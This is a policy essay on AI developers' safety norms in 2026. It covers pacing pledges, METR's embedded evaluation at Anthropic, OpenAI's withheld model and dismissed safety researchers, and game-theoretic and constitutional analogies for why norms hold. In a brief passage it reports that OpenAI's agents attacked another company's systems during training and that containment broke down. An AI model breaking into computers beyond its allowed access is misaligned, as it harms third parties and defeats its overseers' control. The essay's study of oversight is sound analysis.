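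Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and proposed three steps: letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to only the first step. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and said OpenAI would do the same.

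Anthropic took the same position in its share-sale filing, published six weeks later. Mowshowitz reads the filing as Anthropic telling investors that it will bring in evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the industry does. In his reading, Anthropic also puts AI that improves AI at the centre of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The position is consistent with the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. Investors who bought shares in November therefore had no reason to expect Anthropic to slow down before the others.

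METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, from mid-August to late October. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, much of it with the help of AI. On benchmarks, Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. METR had internal disagreements about the estimate. Amodei published his call to slow down in the middle of the period METR studied.

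Anthropic let METR publish this finding but redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could disclose that it relied on redacted material, so readers knew evidence was missing but couldn't check the conclusion. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this drawback. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His second reason has some merit, because publishing the causes of a speed-up could help others speed up too, but it would also justify redacting nearly anything that explains why a company is ahead.

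McCandlish pointed out that this study was separate from the work of the embedded evaluators, which had only just begun. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models stay off limits. It adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, and that Anthropic had become more open during the talks.

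Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also partnering with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic chose both evaluators itself, and its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that the industry has no standards for what evaluators may see and no settled way of paying them. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it has more to lose than METR by offending a developer.

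OpenAI had done less. On 9 October it said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. Two weeks later it disclosed the pilot with METR and Redwood Research and promised to announce continuing partnerships soon. It too had redacted some of the findings. No source shows that it had anyone from outside working there permanently by early December. The companies also had not announced any shared pause or limit on the pace of development, the step in Amodei's essay that would have slowed them down.

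Employees had pressed OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors. At the start of October the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper that urged developers to preserve readable reasoning. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three asked the company to keep its promise on outside monitors and to keep its models open to monitoring. They also feared that their dismissal would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the decision was "not about raising safety concerns". OpenAI agreed with them that keeping models open to monitoring would take a commitment from the whole industry.

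Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected three researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models. Some of them had used disappearing messages. The three said OpenAI never explained in writing which information they had mishandled. They had been warning colleagues that new designs could make models both more capable and harder to understand. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge who is right about the leak. But model design is also one of the subjects that Anthropic keeps from METR, so at both companies outsiders have the least access to design decisions, which are the most likely to make models unreadable.

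On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. President Trump called it morally binding and said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

The accord changed little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had board safety committees and had already promised to admit evaluators. It could change more at Meta and xAI, which have no mission guardians and have published less about how they supervise safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the accord alongside Amodei's essay when explaining METR's access. No comparable step by Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI is publicly known. A board committee chosen by a founder who controls the company may also simply approve the founder's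 decisions. OpenAI's experience suggests that even a committee with strong legal powers can have no visible effect on the most important decisions.

### A norm kept, or damage control?

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a norm of withholding unsafe models held. OpenAI had planned a release, and its customers wanted more capacity than it could supply. The model is not known to have hurt anyone, and few customers would have learned of the test results if it had gone on sale. OpenAI still decided that the model fell short, and cited a standard in explaining why. Altman had explained the August pause in the same way, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. By Hart's test, he was accepting an existing obligation, and he did so without critics forcing him to.

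The other reading is based on the order of events. OpenAI's first halt came after its agents had attacked another company and the victim had made the attack public. By its own account, OpenAI had not until then monitored every training run in which models used tools. Anthropic stopped its evaluations after breaches that went back to April. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and on 30 September a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies. OpenAI confirmed its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet the president.

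Self-interest could explain most of the halts without any norm. A company whose agents break into other people's computers faces lawsuits, and businesses will hesitate to give those agents access to their own systems. Stopping to repair the containment therefore protects the company as well as everyone else. OpenAI also gave up little by pausing, since its August and September pauses covered only 25 days and did not stop all research.

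Public incidents probably explain the timing of the training pauses, and the prospect of investigation gave both companies a reason to make them visible. The restraint still had substance, because a company interested only in appearances could have announced new safeguards and kept training, and OpenAI accepted continuing monitoring costs that few customers will notice. But both companies stopped to fix particular failures and resumed once they were satisfied, while METR found that progress at one of them was speeding up. The halts are therefore evidence for a fairly narrow norm, that a developer should not keep running a model it cannot contain or sell one that ignores its limits, and almost no evidence for a norm against racing.

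OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger precedent than the pauses because the company acted on a test result before the model had caused any known harm outside it. The precedent would be stronger still if OpenAI published the results and the standard the model failed to meet, since outsiders could then check whether the eventual release meets that standard.

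## What keeps such norms in force, and how far the constitutional parallel holds

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra although, as far as outsiders know, no court or regulator had told it to. Vermeule (2013), in *Conventions of Agency Independence*, finds that American officials may obey unwritten rules that no court will enforce because they fear retaliation by other officials, fear a public backlash, or think that a breach would be wrong. He calls their sense of obligation "thin" when they obey from fear of the consequences and "thick" when they have come to accept the rule as a moral one. Outsiders can seldom tell the two apart until someone would clearly gain by breaking the rule.

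### Testing as a repeated game

Game theorists study thin obligations through repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can respond to each other's earlier choices. Suppose two developers decide at each release whether to test fully or cut corners. The table gives one developer's gain from a single release.

| | Rival tests | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 3 | 0 |
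| Developer cuts corners | 5 | 1 |

A developer that expected only one release would cut corners, because it would gain more that way whatever its rival did. Both would then get 1 instead of the 3 they could have had. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the industry in similar terms. Many companies would probably prefer safer development, but each needs to know that the others will do the same.

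Repeated releases give each developer something to lose by cutting corners. Suppose both test until one catches the other cutting corners, after which both cut corners for good. A developer that cuts corners while its rival tests makes a one-off gain of 5 − 3 = 2. If the rival notices, the developer then gets 1 instead of 3 at every later release, a loss of 2 each time. Let w be the weight the developer gives to the next release relative to this one. The release after that has weight w², and so on, so the later losses add up to 2(w + w² + w³ + …) = 2w/(1 − w). Testing is stable if this total is at least 2, which requires w to be at least 0.5. In terms of the original payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1).

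The rival may not notice every breach. Let g be the one-off gain, l the loss at each later release, and q the chance that the rival notices. The expected later loss is q × l × w/(1 − w), and testing is stable when this is at least g. Rearranging gives:

w ≥ g / (g + q × l)

If the rival notices only half the time, the threshold is 2/(2 + 0.5 × 2), or about 0.67. If the rival always notices but a developer that cuts corners alone gets 9, g rises to 6 and the threshold to 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. With both changes, the threshold is about 0.86, so only a very patient developer would keep testing.

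Permanent retaliation deters breaches well, but a false report, like the rumour that hurried ChatGPT's launch, would end testing for good. If the developers instead resumed testing after skipping it for two releases, they could recover from a mistake, but the threshold would rise from 0.5 to about 0.62 because the punishment for a breach would be shorter.

The game counts only the developers' gains, but retaliation means less testing, which endangers everyone else. It also leaves out staff, customers and regulators, who can punish a developer without making any model less safe. Testing also helps the company that does it by finding faults before customers do, so the real gain from testing less may be smaller than 2. But there are more than two leading developers, and one cannot retaliate against a single rival without provoking the rest.

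Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and widening that gap never makes this less likely. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, the leading firm stops developing at some distance ahead of safety research and waits for either the research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

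Their result is more hopeful than the testing game, because a firm may hold back to protect its own future profits. But both firms in the model know how large the risk is. Real executives disagree about the risk, and one who thinks it is small may race even if it is large. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This supports giving outside evaluators the kind of access METR has at Anthropic, provided they can publish what they learn about unreleased models.

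People do not always behave as such models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that players would choose more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, or their prediction that players' attitudes to risk would predict their choices.

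Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also report that falling behind encouraged unsafe choices, but the evidence is weaker, because the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. They looked for both patterns after their main predictions had failed, so others need to repeat the experiment. The players were not running companies, and their choices put only themselves at risk. Still, they responded to their opponent's choices as one would expect from the testing game.

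### Why expecting a decisive lead weakens the norm

The weight w depends on both the developer's patience and the chance that there will be a next release at which the rival can respond. If a developer whose weight would otherwise be 0.9 thinks there is an even chance that the coming release will settle the race, its weight falls to 0.45, too low to sustain testing even if its rival would notice every breach. A decisive lead is also worth more than an ordinary one. If cutting corners while the rival keeps testing is worth 9, the norm fails once the developer puts the chance of a decisive release above one in six.

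In the game, testing collapses from the start if both developers know which release will be the last. Neither can retaliate after the last release, so both will cut corners on it. Since they will do so whatever happens at the release before, a breach at that earlier release also goes unpunished, and the same reasoning applies to every release before it.

Political parties that expect to take turns in office have a reason to show restraint. Vermeule gives the example of a British convention that a new government does not publish its predecessor's confidential papers. Each party probably follows the convention because it expects to lose office one day and leave its own papers behind.

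In *Constitutional Hardball*, Tushnet (2004) uses the title phrase for legal actions that conflict with shared understandings of how politicians should behave. He argues that politicians resort to it when they fear permanent defeat or see a chance to transform the constitutional order permanently. A company that amends its safety framework the day before a launch so that it can say it complied would be doing something similar.

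AI companies have sometimes expected their competition to have a permanent result, as Anthropic reportedly did in its 2023 pitch to investors. Several companies were still competing closely in late 2026. But such a prediction can weaken a norm even if it is wrong, because executives have to decide whether to follow the norm before they know whether the prediction is right.

### Which norms held

| Norm and case | How visible was a breach? | Who could punish it? | Cost of keeping the norm | Outcome |
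|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the board informed (OpenAI, to 2023) | Low; directors relied on executives and staff | The board | Little money, some of the chief executive's freedom | The board dismissed Altman, and he returned in five days |
| Stay behind the frontier (Anthropic, 2024) | Disputed; nobody had written the rule down | Early supporters, by criticising | Very high | Anthropic released Claude 3 |
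| Allow enough time for tests (OpenAI, 2024–25) | Low without leaks | Staff and journalists | Days or weeks per launch | Testing time fell |
| Publish a system card (Google, OpenAI and xAI, 2025) | High | Critics; California since 2026 | Low | Two companies published late, and OpenAI never published a full card for GPT-4.1 |
| Do not build AI for weapons (Google, 2025) | High; the pledge was public | Staff | Defence contracts | Google withdrew the pledge |
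| Pause if safeguards fall behind (Anthropic, 2026) | High; the policy was public | Staff and critics | Very high | Anthropic withdrew the promise |
| Keep two limits on military use (Anthropic, 2026) | High; the dispute was public | Staff and customers | A $200 million agreement, and perhaps billions more | Anthropic kept the limits |
| Keep reasoning out of training rewards (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026) | Very low | Staff and inside evaluators | Unknown | Both disclosed accidental lapses |
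| Withhold a model that falls short (OpenAI, 2026) | Low | Safety staff and OpenAI's safety committee | Sales of an upgrade | OpenAI withheld the model |

Fear of punishment does not fully explain which norms companies kept in these cases. If it did, they would have kept the norms that outsiders can monitor and broken the hidden ones, but Google and Anthropic withdrew public promises knowing that critics would notice. Visibility helped more with system cards, which companies could publish without giving up much. Critics could point to a missing card, and Google and xAI produced theirs within weeks. Outside pressure seems to work best on a company that has little to lose by giving in.

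Anthropic's limits on military use are the hardest case to explain by fear of punishment, because the customer that could harm the company most wanted them removed. Its leaders may have thought that giving in would be wrong, which would be a thick obligation in Vermeule's terms. They may also have expected to lose more in the long run by disappointing staff and customers who trusted the company, which would be a thin one. The public record doesn't show which mattered more.

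The record on hidden norms probably looks better than it should. Outsiders learn about a hidden breach only if someone leaks it or the company discloses it. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their own errors in training, but a developer that concealed a similar breach would not appear in the table.

### How norms lose their force

*How Constitutional Norms Break Down* (Chafetz and Pozen, 2018) distinguishes destroying a norm from decomposing it. Franklin Roosevelt destroyed the two-term tradition by openly running for a third term. Officials decompose a norm when they interpret it more and more loosely while claiming to comply, until it hardly restrains them. Law can also displace a norm, as the Twenty-second Amendment later did. Decomposition is much more common than destruction, because officials who expect criticism for a breach prefer to describe their conduct as normal.

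Officials can loosen a norm by changing what it requires, whom it binds or what excuses a breach. AI companies have used all three methods. OpenAI changed what the testing rule required in practice by treating one week of tests on GPT-4o as enough. The first White House commitments exempted companies behind the frontier. Some clauses excuse a developer for relaxing its safeguards when a rival relaxes its own.

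Chafetz and Pozen argue that quietly revising a norm can be more worrying than openly defying it, and the disputes over system cards in 2025 give this some support. Critics noticed at once that Grok 4 had no card, and xAI's late publication of one left the norm intact. Google argued that an experimental release did not yet require a full report. That argument was harder to answer, and any developer can use it again. But a norm can also be lost when a company drops it openly. Anthropic publicly explained why it was dropping its promise to pause, and the criticism that followed did not restore the promise.

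In *Constitutional Norms*, Postema adds a distinction between people who depart from a norm without challenging it, those who challenge it to reform or replace it, and those who want to destroy it. He argues that each group calls for a different response. xAI's late card belongs in the first group, and a reminder was enough. Anthropic's new safety policy belongs in the second, since the company offered other rules in place of the promise it withdrew. Critics of that policy have to show that the old rule was better, because Anthropic already admits that it changed the rule.

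Some norms deserve to lapse. Chafetz and Pozen point out that long-standing constitutional norms have protected racism and other injustices, so the fact that people follow a norm is not enough reason to defend it. The same caution would apply to the norm of keeping a model's reasoning out of training rewards if models no longer needed to reason in writing to do difficult work.

### Mission guardians and reserve powers compared

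A governor general has precedents to consult, even if they are old or disputed. Byng and King disagreed about an exception to a practice that both knew well. OpenAI's directors had no earlier case to consult of a nonprofit board dismissing the head of a leading AI company. They could not point to an accepted procedure, and the staff could not compare the board's conduct with that of other boards.

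People at OpenAI agreed more about the chief executive's duties than about the board's powers. The staff did not accept that the board could dismiss Altman without explaining why, while the directors believed loss of trust was reason enough. In Canada and Australia, by contrast, both sides agreed on the ordinary rule for the Crown's representative and argued over whether the circumstances justified an exception.

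The greatest difference is in what guardians can find out for themselves. Kerr did not need Whitlam to tell him that the Senate had blocked supply, because the vote was public, and he could justify his decision with facts that every newspaper had reported. OpenAI's directors had to rely on what colleagues told them in confidence, and Anthropic's trustees depend on executives for information. Public facts allow others to judge a decision without relying on the person who made it, though they do not guarantee good judgment. Byng could see how evenly the House was divided and still overestimated Meighen's chances.

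The parallel is closest on whether to give a warning, because OpenAI's directors kept quiet for much the same reason as Kerr. Anthropic's trustees are more like monarchs, since the chief executive, acting alone, cannot dismiss them, so they can object early unless they fear that the founders and employees would together change the trust.

### Who settled the disputes

Elections ended the crises of 1926 and 1975 by deciding who would govern, but they did not settle whether Byng or Kerr had acted properly. Altman's return to OpenAI likewise decided who would run the company but left open whether the directors had been right to dismiss him.

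Employees decided the outcome, and they could do so because Microsoft had offered them jobs. It is therefore only partly true that staff and investors took the place of voters.

Elections also gave the losing side a fairer hearing. Canadians voted about eleven weeks after Byng's refusal, and Australians about a month after the dismissal. Both sides campaigned and gave their reasons. OpenAI's staff decided over a weekend, without seeing the board's evidence and with a large share sale at risk. Voters have financial interests too, but few stood to lose a payment within weeks because of the result. The public, the stated beneficiary of OpenAI's mission, had no say.

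Courts can help settle a constitutional dispute without enforcing anything. Vermeule explains that when judges recognise a convention, they tell politicians what counts as a breach, so those who might retaliate know when to do so. Canada's governments reached their agreement within weeks of such a ruling. Outside evaluators could do something similar by publishing a finding that an AI developer had broken its own policy, even if they could not punish it. They would need to be free to publish findings the developer disliked.

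### Whether an unused power keeps its force

When a guardian never uses its power, executives may be behaving well because the threat works, or they may no longer expect the guardian to act. The royal veto is effectively no longer a threat, since nobody could name an ordinary bill that would justify using it. The power to refuse an election has survived better. It seemed discredited after Byng's defeat, but British Columbia's lieutenant governor used it successfully in 2017. People still understood that it could properly be used when there had been a recent election and another leader was able to govern.

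A disused option can also return suddenly. Vermeule cites the convention, dating from Thomas Jefferson, that presidents address Congress only in writing. On one account, it lasted more than a century because no president before Woodrow Wilson thought of breaking it. Wilson broke it by addressing Congress in person, which no law prohibited.

Guardians can also lose a power if someone removes them. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay by an investment firm, reports that Magnum, the new owner of Ben & Jerry's, decided in late 2025 that the brand's independent directors no longer qualified for their seats and removed them, although the wording of their powers had not changed. The dispute was still in court when Variant wrote.

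A guardian's approval could become a formality even if every launch required it, just as royal assent has become one although every act of Parliament requires it. Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's safety committee would do better to use their lesser powers regularly, by sending back a weak risk report or asking for another week of tests. Executives would then have recent evidence that the guardians might refuse a launch, and the guardians would have practice in explaining themselves.

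### The case against the analogy

Constitutional conventions rest on long practice, which AI companies have not had time to build. OpenAI began in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. The precedents come from a handful of companies, often under the same few leaders, so a single resignation can change what everyone expects. Companies are also easier to replace than countries. Canadians who disliked Byng's decision had to wait for an election, whereas OpenAI's staff could threaten to continue their work at Microsoft the following week.

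A deeper objection to the parallel is that a monarch defers to ministers because voters elected the parliament that supports them, while nobody elected Sam Altman or Dario Amodei. Neither owes a duty to an electorate. By Jennings's third question, whether there is a reason for the rule, the rule that a guardian should almost never act on their own judgment lacks its main justification in an AI company. If OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trustees treated not using their powers as a virtue, they would be copying the convention without the democratic reason for it.

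Guardians still have practical reasons for caution, because they can be wrong and can ruin a company by acting badly. But they lack a king's reason to assume that the executive has the better claim to decide. Lessons about procedure carry over best, such as the value of early information, secure tenure and a chance to warn. State attorneys general provide a weak link to voters. Those of Delaware and California, who obtained safety commitments from OpenAI, are elected, but most AI companies have no charity for them to supervise.

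### Explicit authority, money and records

Vague rules about who can stop a launch favour the executives who are already preparing it. Sharma recommends that companies specify in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes, and who can override it. Variant adds that a right to be consulted is too weak, because directors can listen and then proceed. It proposes writing a guardian's right to block specific actions into the charter, which the board cannot change alone. It cites a 2024 study that found only four of the 19 public benefit corporations then trading on American markets required more than an ordinary vote to weaken their stated mission.

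Explicit authority would have helped less at OpenAI in 2023, where the board already had the power it needed but lacked support. A precise trigger can also pressure the people who measure the risk to report that the model is just below it, as Karnofsky said had happened at Anthropic. Companies can reduce that pressure by having people who do not answer to the launch team measure the risk, and by letting a guardian stop a model for dangers that nobody listed.

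Money addresses a different weakness, the fear that a delay will cause a financial crisis. Sharma wants an estimate of what a 90-day delay would cost, including its effects on customer contracts, forecasts and pay as well as computing bills and cash. A cash reserve can cover the bills but cannot bring back customers who have moved to a rival. For a company as rich as Anthropic, forecasts and pay probably matter more than cash. If managers lose their bonuses when a launch slips, they will resist a delay that the company could easily afford.

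Ownership may also affect how much delay a company can tolerate. Variant points to the drug company Novo Nordisk, where a foundation holds about 28 per cent of the shares but 77 per cent of the votes. It cites research finding that foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as comparable ones, take less risk and survive longer. Foundation ownership may not be what makes these companies patient, since founders may choose it mainly for businesses that are already stable. Variant also warns that such protections make it harder to raise money, which AI developers need a great deal of.

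Companies would find it harder to erode a norm quietly if they had to record each override. Sharma proposes that anyone who overrides a pause must give their name and reasons before the release, and that any bypassed safeguard should be reported promptly to the responsible board committee. Had OpenAI kept such a record for GPT-4o, it would have shown who decided that one week was enough. Records also help later staff see whether an exception has become the usual practice. But executives may write them with the company's lawyers in mind, or withhold them from anyone who would object, so a trustee or outside evaluator needs the right to read them.

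In the testing game, better records raise the chance that someone notices a breach. If that chance rose from 50 to 90 per cent, the weight a developer must place on the next release would fall from 0.67 to about 0.53.

### Protecting safety staff like independent agencies

The people best placed to notice a breach usually work for the executives who would commit it. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found this problem in OpenAI's arrangements at the time. The company's leaders appointed the Safety Advisory Group, its membership changed every year, and nothing in the Preparedness Framework protected members from removal. The board was meant to check the chief executive but relied on a group he controlled for its information.

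Caputo models his remedy on American agencies such as the Federal Reserve, which funds itself with interest on its securities and whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms. He proposes that safety teams report directly to the board and that the board approve appointments to them. The company would limit the grounds for removing team members and set aside funding for the teams that does not depend on its growth. He argues that the case for independence is stronger in a company than in government, because a president is at least supposed to serve the public, while a company's pursuit of profit can conflict with the public good.

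Vermeule gives a reason to doubt that formal protection would be enough. When he wrote, the law let a president dismiss the chair of the Federal Reserve, yet no modern president had done so, because convention protected the position. Members of the National Labor Relations Board were legally protected from dismissal but voted largely along party lines, mainly because presidents appointed people who shared their views. These examples suggest that in an AI company the power to choose safety staff may matter more than the rules for dismissing them. Board approval of appointments is therefore the most valuable part of Caputo's plan, as long as the chief executive does not control the board.

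The disputes at OpenAI in 2026 show the uses and limits of job protection. A rule requiring a written cause and a hearing before the board's safety committee would have let the three dismissed safety researchers respond to a stated accusation, but it would not have saved their jobs if the accusation was true. The rule also would not prevent a company from dividing a safety team among other departments, as the *Financial Times* reported OpenAI had done, unless the board had to approve reorganisations too.

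Caputo concedes that independent teams would slow decisions and use money that could go towards AI's benefits. He also notes that American courts have become more hostile to independent agencies since a 2020 Supreme Court ruling on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. He thinks that companies would still need outside regulation and that OpenAI's board fight showed institutions alone may not be enough.

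### What law can add

The other remedies leave each company's restraint dependent on its rivals, a weakness that codification addresses. Suppose regulators catch half of all breaches in the testing game and impose a fine worth 4. The fine costs a developer that cuts corners 2 on average, so cutting corners alone yields 3, no more than testing alongside its rival. If the rival cuts corners, testing yields 0 and cutting corners yields 1 − 2 = −1. The developer then has no reason to cut corners whatever its rival does, even if it gives no weight to future payoffs. But a fine as small as California's would have little effect.

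Legislators also have to choose words that companies cannot easily reinterpret, unlike "normally" in the Scotland Act, but more precise rules may soon be out of date. A legislature could instead leave the choice of tests to experts and regulate the procedure, by requiring a company to state how long it tested, who approved the launch and who objected.

American medical regulation is an example of stronger enforcement. Rost rates the Food and Drug Administration's rules for AI medical devices as strong on accountability, because the agency reviews evidence before a device is sold, collects reports of harm afterwards and can withdraw a product. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 such devices. Most were narrow systems whose performance its reviewers could still assess, and three-quarters of them were in radiology. None of the devices used generative AI.
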